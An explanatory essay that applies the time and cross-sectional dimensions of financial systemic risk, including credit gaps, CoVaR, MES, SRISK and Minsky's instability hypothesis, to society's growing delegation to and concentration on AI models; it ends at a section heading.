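# The time and cross-sectional dimensions of systemic risk, applied to society's dependence on AI

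## What are the two dimensions of systemic risk, and what is dependence on AI?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system society relies on will fail, rather than one firm within it. The idea comes from finance, where a banking crisis can cut off credit to an entire economy. Financial regulators divide this risk into a time dimension, which is how total risk in the system grows and shrinks over the years, and a cross-sectional dimension, which is how risk is distributed across institutions at any one moment. People and institutions now hand a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence, much of it to models from a few companies. This raises the question of whether the slow growth of reliance on AI behaves like a credit boom, and whether sharing a few models is like banks all holding the same loans.

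### Why safe banks do not add up to a safe system

Bank supervisors have traditionally taken a microprudential approach, which means they examine one bank at a time. They check that each bank has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and compare the bank with its peers. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) summarizes this approach as the view that the financial system will be stable if every bank is sound. Andrew Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' own bank in Basel, thought that trying to keep every bank sound was both too ambitious and insufficient. In his view, the occasional failure of one bank does little harm, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure weakens market discipline. Supervising banks one by one also misses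 the harm they can do to each other when they all act sensibly at once.

In a recession, a bank's borrowers look riskier, so it tightens its lending standards, and no supervisor would tell it not to. But if every bank tightens, healthy firms lose their funding, the economy shrinks further, and the banks' existing loans get worse. Selling assets as prices fall has a similar effect, because the sales push prices down for everyone. It is a fallacy of composition to assume that what is prudent for each bank is prudent for the whole system, and banks can cause this harm without anyone being reckless or stupid. The same problem arises in a boom, when banks expand lending together. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, asked whether anyone could reasonably expect a bank manager to accept a sure loss of market share now in the hope of winning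 it back in a future slump. That is probably too much to expect, and one manager's restraint would not prevent the slump anyway.

Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because it comes from the collective behaviour of the people inside the system. A microprudential supervisor treats risk as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the banks and each bank has to withstand it.

Supervisors who look at banks one at a time also miss correlation. Suppose that a country has a hundred banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one bank fails a year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all hundred banks hold the same mortgages, so they fail together, then no banks fail in ninety-nine years out of a hundred, and all of them fail in the remaining year. The average number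 of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the risk that a supervisor would estimate for any single bank.

Macroprudential regulators treat the banks as a portfolio, decide how large a loss on the whole portfolio society can tolerate, and use that limit to set a standard for each bank. As Borio put it, for a strict macroprudentialist the soundness of every bank is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound system. Crockett noted that this approach could require more or less total capital than the traditional method, depending on how large the banks are and how closely their exposures match.

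### Where the scheme came from

Clement (2010), in *The term "macroprudential"*, traced the word through the BIS archives to a June 1979 meeting of bank supervisors, at a time of concern about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. A Bank of England document from that October already contains the core argument that each bank's growth may look sustainable while the growth of lending as a whole is not. A working party then used the term seven times in a fourteen-page report to central bank governors. A draft press statement in 1980 mentioned it, but the governors left it out of the final version because some felt it might make the supervisors' work look inadequate. The first public use Clement found was in a 1986 report on financial innovation.

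Crockett's speech of September 2000 defined the term more sharply, and Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, developed it in the 2003 paper under the two headings that regulators use today. Until the financial crisis of 2007–2009 this was a specialist interest, and the debate was mostly about the time dimension. The crisis drew much wider attention to the subject. An internet search by Clement in early 2010 found about 5,000 references for 2000 to 2007 and 123,000 since January 2008. Alarm over banks that were "too big to fail" also brought the cross-sectional dimension to the fore. Borio had written in 2003 that "we are all (to some extent) macroprudentialists now", and a lecture in July 2010 repeated the line without the words in brackets. Officials now commonly use the classification. For example, *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* (Detken,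 Fahr and Lang, 2018) took it from Borio's paper as the starting point for a European Central Bank risk indicator.

### The time dimension and the cross-sectional dimension

Borio's lecture *Implementing a macroprudential framework* (2010) gives the most compact version of the scheme, with one source of trouble and one policy principle for each dimension.

| | Time dimension | Cross-sectional dimension |
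|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | How total risk changes over the years | How risk lies across institutions at one moment |
| Source of system-wide distress | Procyclicality | Common exposures and interlinkages |
| Policy principle | Build up buffers in good times, draw them down in bad times | Charge each institution for its contribution to total risk |

Procyclicality is the tendency of a system to take more risk when times are good, which amplifies its booms and busts. Rising asset prices encourage lending, and the lending pushes asset prices higher. Few borrowers default while this lasts, so banks set less aside for losses and lend on easier terms. Crockett suggested thinking of risk as building up during the boom and materialising in the recession. He considered this more helpful than the common view that risk falls in a boom and rises in a recession. Nobody can predict what will set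 off the reversal, or when, so the remedy is to build a buffer rather than rely on a forecast. Capital is also cheapest to raise in good times.

A buffer at least helps banks survive the bust. It is less clear whether it can also achieve the more ambitious aim of slowing the boom. The evidence was mixed when Borio reviewed it. Spain made its banks set aside more against losses in good years, which made them more resilient but seems to have had little effect on the credit boom.

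In the cross-section, a common exposure is a source of loss that many institutions share, so that they fail together, like the mortgages held by the hundred banks above. An interlinkage is a direct connection, such as a loan from one bank to another, through which one failure can cause the next. Borio's 2003 paper argues that common exposures are the greater problem, though it accepts that failures also spread through interlinkages, as in the popular picture of falling dominoes. The costly crises, such as those in Japan and the Nordic countries around 1990, came from common exposures.

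The principle here is to set each institution's standards according to the risk it adds to the system. Larger banks would usually face tighter standards, but small institutions that each look unimportant can still be, in Borio's phrase, "systemically important as a group". In the American banking crisis of the Great Depression, for example, the largest banks did not generate the turmoil.

Borio offered the division as an analytical convenience, and real crises usually involve both dimensions, since banks accumulate the same assets during booms. But the division matters in practice because each dimension needs its own instruments. A measure of the build-up, such as the credit-to-GDP gap (how far the ratio of private credit to GDP has risen above its long-run trend), doesn't show which bank contributes most to the danger, and estimates of each bank's contribution can look reassuring at the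 top of a boom.

### A different meaning in European law

The comparison with banking needs the financial sense of "systemic risk", which differs from the sense in European AI law. Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These risks must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or harms, and be able to spread through the products that others build on the models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this definition goes against decades of work on finance, which looks for systemic risk in how components interact, not in their individual properties. An old, modest model that ran in every hospital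 in a country would probably fall outside the Act's definition, but a macroprudential regulator would consider it one of the most serious risks.

### Use, delegation, dependence and concentration

Applying these dimensions to AI also requires care in choosing the counterpart of a bank's risk. Surveys usually report use, measured by how many firms have adopted AI or how often people turn to it. Use is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the AI stopped working.

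Delegation is narrower than use and means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution used to handle. A lawyer who has a model write a contract has delegated the drafting, while one who drafts the contract and then asks the model to look for mistakes is using AI but has delegated very little.

Dependence on AI is the loss that would follow if the AI were withdrawn or wrong, given the skills and substitutes that remain. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a similar idea for financial firms, sorting their AI systems by how critical each one is to an important service and how easily the firm could carry on without it. A bank that uses an AI assistant for customer queries can fall back on its staffed call centre, but a bank that replaced its rule-based payment-monitoring software with an AI model and then scrapped the old software has no fallback. Shelby's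 most useful point is that many documented fallbacks would not work in practice. Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the people are still employed, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to stay good at it.

A hospital can depend heavily on AI that it uses only lightly. In a hypothetical example, one hospital runs all of its 60,000 scans a year through an AI system, but a radiologist reads every scan first, without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI serves as a second opinion. If the supplier went bankrupt overnight, the radiologists would miss a few things that the AI would have caught, but the hospital would otherwise carry on. A second hospital uses AI for only 900 scans a year, the head scans of suspected stroke patients who arrive at night. It bought the system to replace its night radiologists, and has ended their contract. If the system fails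 at night, nobody in the building can read the scans.

Errors follow the same pattern as outages. AI systems often fail by getting worse while they keep running, which Shelby calls silent degradation. Suppose both hospitals install a new scanner whose images the AI often misreads. At the first hospital, the radiologists disagree with the AI more and more, and somebody investigates. At the second, the answers still arrive on time and in the usual format, so the staff have no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

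Under this definition, dependence is different from benefit. The night-time AI may be no better than the radiologists it replaced, in which case the hospital gained only the money it saved. Withdrawing the AI would still cause a large loss now, because the comparison is with what remains, not with what was there before. Delegation also does not have to produce dependence. The second hospital could have handed over the night scans and still kept a radiologist on call who read a batch unaided every week. That would have cost money every month with no visible return, which is probably why many institutions would not do it.

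Concentration is the degree to which users rely on a small number of models or suppliers. It is a property of all users together, so no hospital can detect it by examining only itself. Suppose fifty hospitals have made the same choice as the second one, and each has a sensible plan to send its scans to a nearby hospital if its AI fails. The plan works if the hospitals use different systems, but if they all use the same one, they all lose it at once and the nearby hospital needs help too. Assuming that the plans will work together because each is sensible on its own is the same fallacy of composition that Crockett described for banks in a recession.

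### Two comparisons to test

The candidate for the time dimension is the slow growth of delegation to AI, which may build up as credit does in a boom. When AI works well, people delegate more, practise less and let the alternatives go, and none of this shows as long as the AI keeps working. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models this formally, treating the work that people could not check or redo without AI as debt and their unaided ability as capital. The comparison holds only if people lose skills or substitutes as they delegate more. Its weak point is that credit booms end, whereas delegation to AI might simply continue, a prospect that some AI researchers call gradual disempowerment.

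For AI, the cross-sectional dimension may be reliance on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products and services run. The shared model corresponds to the shared mortgages. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make this comparison directly in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treating a common foundation model as an exposure that does not diversify away however many AI agents run on it. Whether the comparison holds outside the paper's model depends on facts about AI systems that market shares do not settle. Two hospitals with different suppliers may be running the same foundation model. Even separately built models may get the same scans wrong, in which case a market with many suppliers would be less diverse than it looks.

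## How does finance measure each dimension?

Regulators track how risk builds up over time mainly by measuring how much a country has borrowed. They mainly use share prices to measure how risk is spread across institutions.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The standard measure for the time dimension is the credit-to-GDP gap. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, tells every national authority to calculate it and gives the method in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010).

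The calculation starts with the ratio of credit to GDP in each quarter. Credit here means everything that households and non-financial firms owe, whether to local banks, foreign banks or bondholders. The definition is broad because banks suffer when a borrowing boom ends, even if other lenders financed most of it, and because the broad measure predicted banking trouble considerably better than a narrow one. It excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and would obscure a rise in private borrowing.

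A high ratio isn't alarming in itself, because borrowing tends to outgrow the economy as a financial system develops. The next step is therefore to estimate a long-run trend, using a standard statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter finds the trend line that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The first term grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend copies the data, and as λ becomes very large, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study ordinary business cycles use a λ of 1,600 for quarterly data. The Basel Committee uses 400,000, which gives a much smoother trend, because credit cycles last roughly four times as long. By the usual conversion rule, λ rises with the fourth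 power of the cycle's length, and 1,600 × 4<sup>4</sup> is about 410,000. The filter is also one-sided, meaning that the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because a regulator at the time would not have had later figures.

The gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. A simple rule converts the gap into a countercyclical capital buffer, which is capital that banks must hold on top of their usual requirements. The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and investments with riskier ones counting for more.

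| Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 0 |
| Between 2 and 10 points | 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8 |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% |

If a country's credit is 120 per cent of GDP and the trend is 112 per cent, the gap is 8 points and the buffer is 2.5% × 6 ÷ 8, or 1.875 per cent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra €1.875 billion of capital. A cut in the buffer takes effect at once, but banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, so the gap is only useful if it opens well before the crisis.

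The committee tested other indicators before it settled on credit. Low loan losses were a poor signal because losses are low in moderate expansions as well as extreme ones, and a rule based on them would have required very high buffers early in every expansion. Property and share prices rose above trend during booms but fell back long before banks got into trouble, so a regulator who followed them would have released the buffer too soon. Bank profits worked well for the United States and Britain before 2007 and for Spain in the early 1990s, but poorly elsewhere.

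Even so, the formula is only a starting point for a decision. In the example above, a recession that cut GDP by 5 per cent would push the ratio from 120 to about 126 per cent without any new lending. The trend would hardly move, so the formula would give the maximum buffer during the recession. The current guidelines, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keep the gap as the common reference but warn authorities against applying it mechanically. They also let authorities keep some buffer in ordinary times, so that banks have capital to draw on after a sudden shock unrelated to credit. This is sensible, because a shock such as a pandemic would not show up in the credit gap beforehand.

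### A statistical objection and a practical reply

Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, showed that the filter can create cycles that are not in the data. He considered a random walk, a series whose next step nobody can predict, which is roughly how share prices behave. After filtering, its deviations from trend follow smooth, predictable waves whose pattern depends on the choice of λ. Changes in American share prices and consumer spending had shown little predictability before filtering, but afterward the past values of each series seemed useful for predicting the future values of both.

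A one-sided filter uses no future data, but Hamilton found that it still produces artificial patterns. Its trend can also differ greatly from that of a two-sided filter. For American share prices in the 2000s, the two-sided trend was almost flat, while the one-sided trend rose in the expansions and fell in the recessions, because an observer in early 2009 couldn't know that prices were about to recover. Hamilton also estimated λ from the data for a range of economic series and got values around 1 or lower, far below 1,600. He proposed forecasting each value from four earlier ones and treating the forecast error as the cycle.

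Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accepted these criticisms but still defended the gap. They argued that, because there is no agreed theory of how much credit is too much, any gap is only an indicator and should be judged by whether it predicts crises. They compared several gaps using data from 42 economies between 1970 and 2017, a sample that included 34 banking crises. Their score can be read as the chance that the gap is larger in a random quarter before a crisis than in a random quiet quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. No alternative beat the Basel gap by a statistically significant margin. Hamilton's method, applied to each country with only the data available at the time, mostly had no significant predictive power.

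Later work has narrowed the difference. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises* (2020), a follow-up on 41 economies, reports that Hamilton's method does slightly better than the Basel gap if all countries share the same coefficients. The improvement would spare a policymaker about one wrong call in ten years. Moura (2022), in a comment with the same title as Hamilton's paper, *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, found that Hamilton's method also produces predictable cycles from a random walk.

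For euro area countries, though, Detken and colleagues gave the Basel gap a score of only 0.67, against about 0.85 for their own indicator, which combines credit with property prices, share prices and other data. They also pointed out that a long boom raises the trend. If the ratio in the example rose from 120 to 124 per cent while the trend rose from 112 to 118, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 6. The buffer would then fall from 1.875 to 1.25 per cent, although the country was deeper in debt.

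Hamilton is probably right that the credit gap doesn't measure a real cycle, and Drehmann and Yetman are right that a regulator can still use it. But their defence works only because finance has had dozens of crises on which to test the gap. That answer to Hamilton isn't available for a gap measure of something with no record of crises, such as delegation to AI.

### The system as a portfolio

Economists measure the cross-sectional dimension by adapting a method banks use to manage their own risk. A bank looks at its total losses on bad days and works out how much each trading desk contributes to them. A macroprudential regulator, who already treats the banks as a portfolio, can work out how much each bank contributes to the financial system's losses in the same way.

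Two common measures of a portfolio's risk are value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall. VaR is the loss that the portfolio exceeds only in the worst few per cent of cases, say the worst 5 per cent. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases, so it reflects the severity of rare disasters, which VaR does not. For example, two portfolios could both have a 5 per cent VaR of €10 million even if one loses an average of €11 million in its worst 5 per cent of cases and the other loses an average of €80 million.

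Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, extended VaR to the system. The "Co" stands for conditional, and their main measure compares the system's VaR in two situations:

ΔCoVaR of a bank = (VaR of the system when the bank is in distress) − (VaR of the system when the bank is in its median state)

Estimates of ΔCoVaR from the weekly share returns of 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013 were only loosely related to the firms' own VaR. A supervisor who looked at each firm's risk in isolation would therefore have had a poor idea of which firms endangered the system.

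Marginal expected shortfall (MES) reverses the condition. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, defined it as a firm's expected loss when the system as a whole is doing badly:

MES of a bank = average loss on the bank's shares on the market's worst 5 per cent of days

In a year of about 250 trading days, that means averaging over twelve or thirteen days. Although MES is simple, it helped explain, together with leverage (how much a firm borrows relative to its own capital), which firms did worst in the 2007–2009 crisis. A firm's volatility and its expected shortfall on its own bad days explained little.

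The two teams disagree about whether to condition on the firm's distress or the system's. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm, which would probably suffer in a financial crisis but whose own troubles would be almost no evidence about the health of the banks. The firm would have a high MES and a low ΔCoVaR, so they think a measure like MES captures a firm's exposure to a crisis, not the danger it poses to others. Acharya and colleagues reply that their measure compares all firms in the same event, a crisis, whereas ΔCoVaR uses a different event for each firm. Under some assumptions, ΔCoVaR also gives a low-volatility firm and a high-volatility firm the same score if their returns are equally correlated with the market. Neither team can establish from share prices alone which firms would cause a crisis, and Adrian and Brunnermeier state that their measure is not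 causal.

SRISK adds the balance sheet. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, defined it as the capital a firm would be expected to lack if the stock market fell by more than 10 per cent in a month:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × market value of shares × (1 − expected fall in the shares)

Here k is the share of its assets that a firm should fund with its own capital, which they set at 8 per cent. Suppose a bank has debts of $920 billion and shares worth $80 billion, exactly the 8 per cent it needs. If its shares would lose half their value in such a crash, it would have $40 billion of capital and $960 billion of assets. It would need capital worth 8 per cent of those assets, or $76.8 billion, so its SRISK is the shortfall of $36.8 billion.

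To measure SRISK for the whole system, Brownlees and Engle add up firms' shortfalls and ignore surpluses, because healthy banks are unlikely to rescue weak ones in a crisis. According to a 2020 note in the Federal Reserve's FEDS Notes series, SRISK is generally too low because of how it defines a shortfall, and treating negative values as zero does not correct the bias.

### Why contributions should add up

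If a regulator charges each institution for its share of the total risk, the shares should sum to the total. Otherwise, the regulator either charges for risk that doesn't exist or leaves some risk uncharged, and a bank could lower its charge by splitting in two or merging with a rival, without changing the total risk.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) passes this test when the regulator weights each bank by its size and takes the system to be the banks themselves. The system's loss on any day is the weighted sum of the banks' losses, so the same holds for the average over the system's worst days. Suppose three banks make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a system and have an MES of 4, 6 and 10 per cent. They contribute 2, 1.8 and 2 percentage points. The smallest bank contributes as much as the largest, and the three contributions add up to the system's expected shortfall of 5.8 per cent.

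Banks' ΔCoVaR figures can't be added up in this way, as Borio noted in 2010. Each figure measures the whole system's loss under a different condition, so the same loss can be counted many times. In the earlier example, a hundred equal banks all hold the same mortgages, so the whole system is in distress whenever any one of them is. If a collapse would cost the system 30 per cent of its value, each bank has a ΔCoVaR of about 30 percentage points, and the hundred figures add up to about 3,000 points.

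Adrian and Brunnermeier regard this property as a strength. If a regulator split a dangerous bank into ten identical pieces, each piece would keep the ΔCoVaR of the original. This is right in one sense, because the pieces would still fail together. Their dollar version multiplies each figure by the firm's size, which removes the crudest double counting, but the total still need not equal the system's VaR. ΔCoVaR is better suited to identifying firms that would fail together than to dividing the cost of systemic risk among them, and Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using it to set taxes on that risk.

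### Why one measure cannot do both jobs

Borio's main claim about measurement was that, given what was known at the time, no single measure could work for both dimensions, and that it was dangerous to expect one to. The credit-to-GDP gap is one number for a whole country, so it cannot rank that country's banks.

Measures based on share prices fail in the time dimension for a less obvious reason. The financial system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable, which Borio and his BIS colleague Mathias Drehmann called the "paradox of financial instability". In a boom, share prices are high and volatility is low. Banks look well capitalised because the market value of their shares has risen faster than their debts. Investors ask for little extra return on risky loans. These conditions are partly a sign that people are taking a lot of risk, even though they make risk look low.

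The SRISK formula shows this effect. Suppose the bank in the earlier example borrows another $280 billion during a boom. Its share price doubles and, because markets are calm, its shares now seem likely to lose only 30 per cent in a crash.

| | Before the boom | In the boom | Boom debts at pre-boom market values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $920bn | $1,200bn | $1,200bn |
| Market value of shares | $80bn | $160bn | $80bn |
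| Expected fall in a crash | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| SRISK | $36.8bn | 0 (surplus of $7.0bn) | $59.2bn |

The bank has borrowed heavily and its measured risk has disappeared. If its capital requirement depended on this figure, the bank could borrow even more. In the bust the figure would jump, and the bank would have to cut its lending at the worst time. Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, also argued that any requirement based on current estimates of risk would be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis.

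The record of SRISK in the 2000s fits Borio's claim well. As early as the first quarter of 2005, it ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top contributors of American firms, an impressive list in hindsight. But the total across all firms showed the system's capital eroding only from July 2007, weeks before the French bank BNP Paribas reported funding problems that August. Borio wanted at least a year's warning. Brownlees and Engle report that rises in total SRISK predicted falls in industrial production and higher unemployment up to a year later. That is a useful early warning for the economy, but it comes after the financial trouble has begun rather than while the risk is building.

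Adrian and Brunnermeier answer Borio better with a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR. They used each firm's size, leverage, reliance on short-term funding and share valuation, together with market conditions, to predict its ΔCoVaR up to two years ahead. The forward-looking version was relatively high during the credit boom of 2003–2006, when the ordinary one was low. Its value at the end of 2006 explained more than a third of the differences between firms during the crisis. So a measure based on market prices can give some warning in the time dimension and still distinguish between firms.

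However, the forward version does so by no longer taking current prices at face value. Borio had allowed that market-based measures might serve as contrarian indicators after suitable adjustment. The forward version has also been tested on only one major crisis, and the forecast made a year later, at the end of 2007, explained only a fifth of the differences between firms. Borio's claim therefore looks right for any measure that takes current prices at face value, but slightly too strong as a general rule. The European Central Bank still uses separate indicators for the two tasks. The one that Detken and colleagues built tracks the slow build-up, while another uses market prices to monitor stress over a shorter horizon.

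The paradox also affects stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how banks would cope with a hypothetical recession or crash. A test that uses boom-time prices and correlations makes the system look sturdier than it is, so it underestimates the damage from even a harsh scenario. Borio thought that such tests had given policymakers a false sense of security before 2007. The bank in the table would pass a test based on the middle column and fail one based on the last, although its debts are the same in both. A pass in calm times is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the supervisor replaces the calm-time inputs with ones from a bad period. Borio suggested doing the same when measuring each bank's contribution.

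### What data the measures need

How much of this toolkit could carry over to AI depends on whether four kinds of data, or good substitutes for them, exist there.

The credit-to-GDP gap requires a countable stock. Debt is measured in money, so a statistician can add a mortgage in Madrid to a corporate bond in Milan and divide the total by GDP. The count still takes care, for example to avoid including the same debt twice when a bank repackages loans as securities.

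The credit gap also needs a long history that includes crises. Drehmann and Yetman used a country's gap only once they had more than ten years of quarterly data, and Detken and colleagues found the signal less robust in euro area countries whose series covered just ten to fifteen years. Crises come about once every 20 to 25 years in a given country, so even a fairly long national record may contain only one or two. Researchers therefore pool countries, which assumes that a credit boom in Korea resembles one in Sweden. The cross-sectional measures have a milder version of this problem, because days of extreme loss are rare by definition.

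The third requirement is market prices. ΔCoVaR, MES and SRISK all rely on investors revaluing each large institution every trading day. Supervisors could estimate a single bank's chance of failure from their own files, but Borio doubted that they could estimate the correlations between banks this way. These methods largely miss banks with no traded shares.

Finally, regulators need data on who is exposed to whom. Two banks' shares may fall together because one has lent to the other or because both hold the same mortgages, and ΔCoVaR picks up both effects without separating them. A limit on loans between banks would help only in the first case. Even the countercyclical buffer depends on this data, since a bank that lends abroad must hold a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where its borrowers are.

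## Does growing delegation to AI resemble a credit boom?

In a credit boom, calm makes people more willing to borrow, the borrowing makes the financial system more fragile, and the fragility eventually ends the calm. Growing delegation to AI resembles a credit boom only if it has a counterpart to each of these steps, since many things grow for years without being booms.

### How calm breeds leverage

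The best-known account of the process comes from the American economist Hyman Minsky. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he treated borrowing as an exchange of money now for money later. A firm that borrows to buy a machine or a building commits itself to payments, which it expects to make from future profits. Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups by how well their income covers those payments.

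Suppose three firms each owe €100 million. This year each has to pay 5 per cent interest and repay €10 million of the loan, or €15 million in all.

- A firm that earns €20 million can pay everything out of its income. This is hedge finance.
- A firm that earns €8 million can pay the interest but not the repayment, so it has to replace part of the old loan with a new one. This is speculative finance.
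- A firm that earns €3 million can't even pay the interest. It has to sell assets or borrow more, and if it borrows, its debt grows every year. This is Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi, who paid his early investors with money from later ones.

An economy of hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a shock, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. If interest rates rise from 5 to 9 per cent, the firm that earns €8 million now owes €9 million in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower, although its own behaviour hasn't changed. If many such firms have to sell assets at once, prices collapse. Minsky's central claim was that long prosperity turns a stable economy into an unstable one, so a crash doesn't need an outside cause.

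Guzman and Howitt (2015), in *Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, worked out what people must believe for good times to lead to more borrowing, as in Minsky's account. If people have to estimate the odds of a crisis from experience, ten quiet years look like evidence that the economy has become safer, so they save less for emergencies and borrow more. People who already knew the true odds would learn nothing from those years and would have no reason to borrow more. The result holds both for people who weigh all the evidence correctly and for people who follow a rule of thumb. Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015), in *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, built a related model in which investors rationally grow more optimistic in good times, borrow more and move into projects they would once have thought too risky.

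*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) compared stock market volatility in 60 countries, going back as far as 211 years, with the dates of 259 banking crises. Long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, most strongly after about five years, but the level of volatility did not. In the smaller set of countries with good data on lending, these spells also led to heavier lending and higher leverage among financial firms.

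### A model of cognitive debt

Meng applies Minsky's scheme to thinking. Each person in the model has two stocks, unaided ability (k) and cognitive debt (b), which is the work the person produced with AI and couldn't check or redo alone. In each period people choose a, the share of demanding work they hand to AI, and x, the effort they put into deliberate practice, such as working through a derivation by hand. Two laws of motion then give the stocks for the next period:

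next k = (1 − δ) × k + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × x

next b = (1 + r) × b + d(a) − ρ × x

In the law for ability, δ is the rate at which skill fades, ℓ(1 − a) is what people learn from the work they still do themselves, and ν is the ability that a unit of practice adds. In the law for debt, r is the rate at which old debt compounds. Meng includes compounding because gaps in a person's foundations make it harder to learn the next thing or notice the next mistake. New debt, d(a), rises ever more steeply as people delegate more, and ρ is the debt that a unit of practice clears. Leverage in the model is B/K, the ratio of total debt to total ability.

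Take someone with k = 1 and b = 0.3 who hands half the demanding work to AI and doesn't practise. For illustration, let skill fade by 4 per cent a period and debt compound at 10 per cent, with learning equal to 0.05 × (1 − a) and new debt equal to 0.1 × a². After one period:

next k = 0.96 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.985

next b = 1.10 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.355

Ability has fallen by 1.5 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice, while debt has grown by 18 per cent. Leverage has risen from 0.30 to 0.36.

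In a normal period, none of this affects the person's output, which is k × G(a), where G is the factor by which AI multiplies what the person could do alone. Output depends on b only in what Meng calls the stress state, when the AI is down, makes a confident mistake or is given a task beyond its abilities. Output then falls by an amount proportional to b.

People in the model can see whether a crisis has happened, but they can't see total leverage or the true chance of a crisis. They estimate the chance from experience:

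next estimate = (1 − λ) × estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 after a quiet period)

If λ is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0.30, one quiet period lowers it to 0.27. In the worked period, then, leverage rose by a fifth while perceived risk fell by a tenth. After ten quiet periods the estimate is about 0.10, and a crisis at that point would raise it only to 0.19, still well below the initial 0.30. Since the main drawback of relying on AI is what happens when it fails, a lower estimate leads people to delegate more, which adds to the debt.

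Meng also applies Minsky's three groups to AI use. An analyst in the hedge position could do all her current work without AI. In the speculative position she couldn't, but the AI covers the shortfall as long as she has it. In the Ponzi position she falls behind faster than any feasible amount of practice could make up, and keeps her output steady only by delegating more and more. In Meng's simulation, the boundaries between the positions are at leverage of 0.5 and 1.2. If the person in the example keeps delegating half the work and never practises, leverage passes 0.5 in the third period and 1.2 in the tenth.

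### What each result depends on

The main result is that perceived risk falls while true risk rises. The fall in perceived risk follows from the belief rule, because an average of past outcomes must fall when nothing goes wrong. The rule assumes that people misunderstand their situation. Meng accepts that someone who knew that risk depends on leverage, and could work out how leverage was changing, might not lower their estimate of risk during a quiet spell. Guzman and Howitt found a similar distinction in finance, although people in their model can be wrong simply because they have too little evidence.

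The other half of the result requires leverage to rise. Leverage is debt divided by ability, so it rises whenever debt grows faster than ability, and fading skill pushes it up. Meng instead assumes that debt compounds faster than skill decays, on the grounds that leverage might otherwise correct itself. But if debt in the example compounded at only 3 per cent, more slowly than skill fades, leverage would still rise from 0.30 to 0.34. Meng's proof also leaves out practice, which makes it easier for debt to outgrow ability. Elsewhere in the model, people practise until more effort isn't worthwhile. If a unit of practice added one unit of ability and cleared one unit of debt, practice of just 0.046 in the worked period would have kept leverage at 0.30. Whether leverage rises in calm times therefore depends on how much people practise, which is an empirical question.

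The compounding term has an odder consequence if the same person gives up AI completely and does all the work alone, but without any extra practice. After ten periods, ability has risen from 1 to 1.08, yet debt has grown from 0.30 to 0.78 and leverage has more than doubled, to 0.72. This is hard to defend, because Meng also describes cognitive debt as the gap between what tasks demand and what a person can do. That gap ought to shrink as ability grows, so it probably doesn't compound like an unpaid loan.

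Meng also has to assume that growing trust in AI outweighs its falling quality. In the model, AI gets worse as people rely on it, because developers train new systems on AI-generated text and fewer people can catch the errors. Worse AI is less attractive, which slows delegation, and Meng says that without this assumption the boom could weaken or reverse. The assumption doesn't account for the effect of people's falling ability, which should also slow the boom, because Meng's first proposition is that people with less ability gain less from AI and so use it less.

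Meng next shows that expected losses are convex in leverage, meaning that each further rise in leverage adds more to them than the last. The expected loss is the chance of a crisis multiplied by its size, and Meng assumes that both grow with leverage. If higher leverage doubles the chance from 5 to 10 per cent and the damage from €10 billion to €20 billion, the expected loss quadruples from €0.5 billion to €2 billion. The effect must eventually weaken, because a probability can't exceed 1, and Meng's proposition covers only leverage near a "fragility threshold". The logic is sound, but the result adds little to Meng's assumptions.

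### Do people patch failures with more AI?

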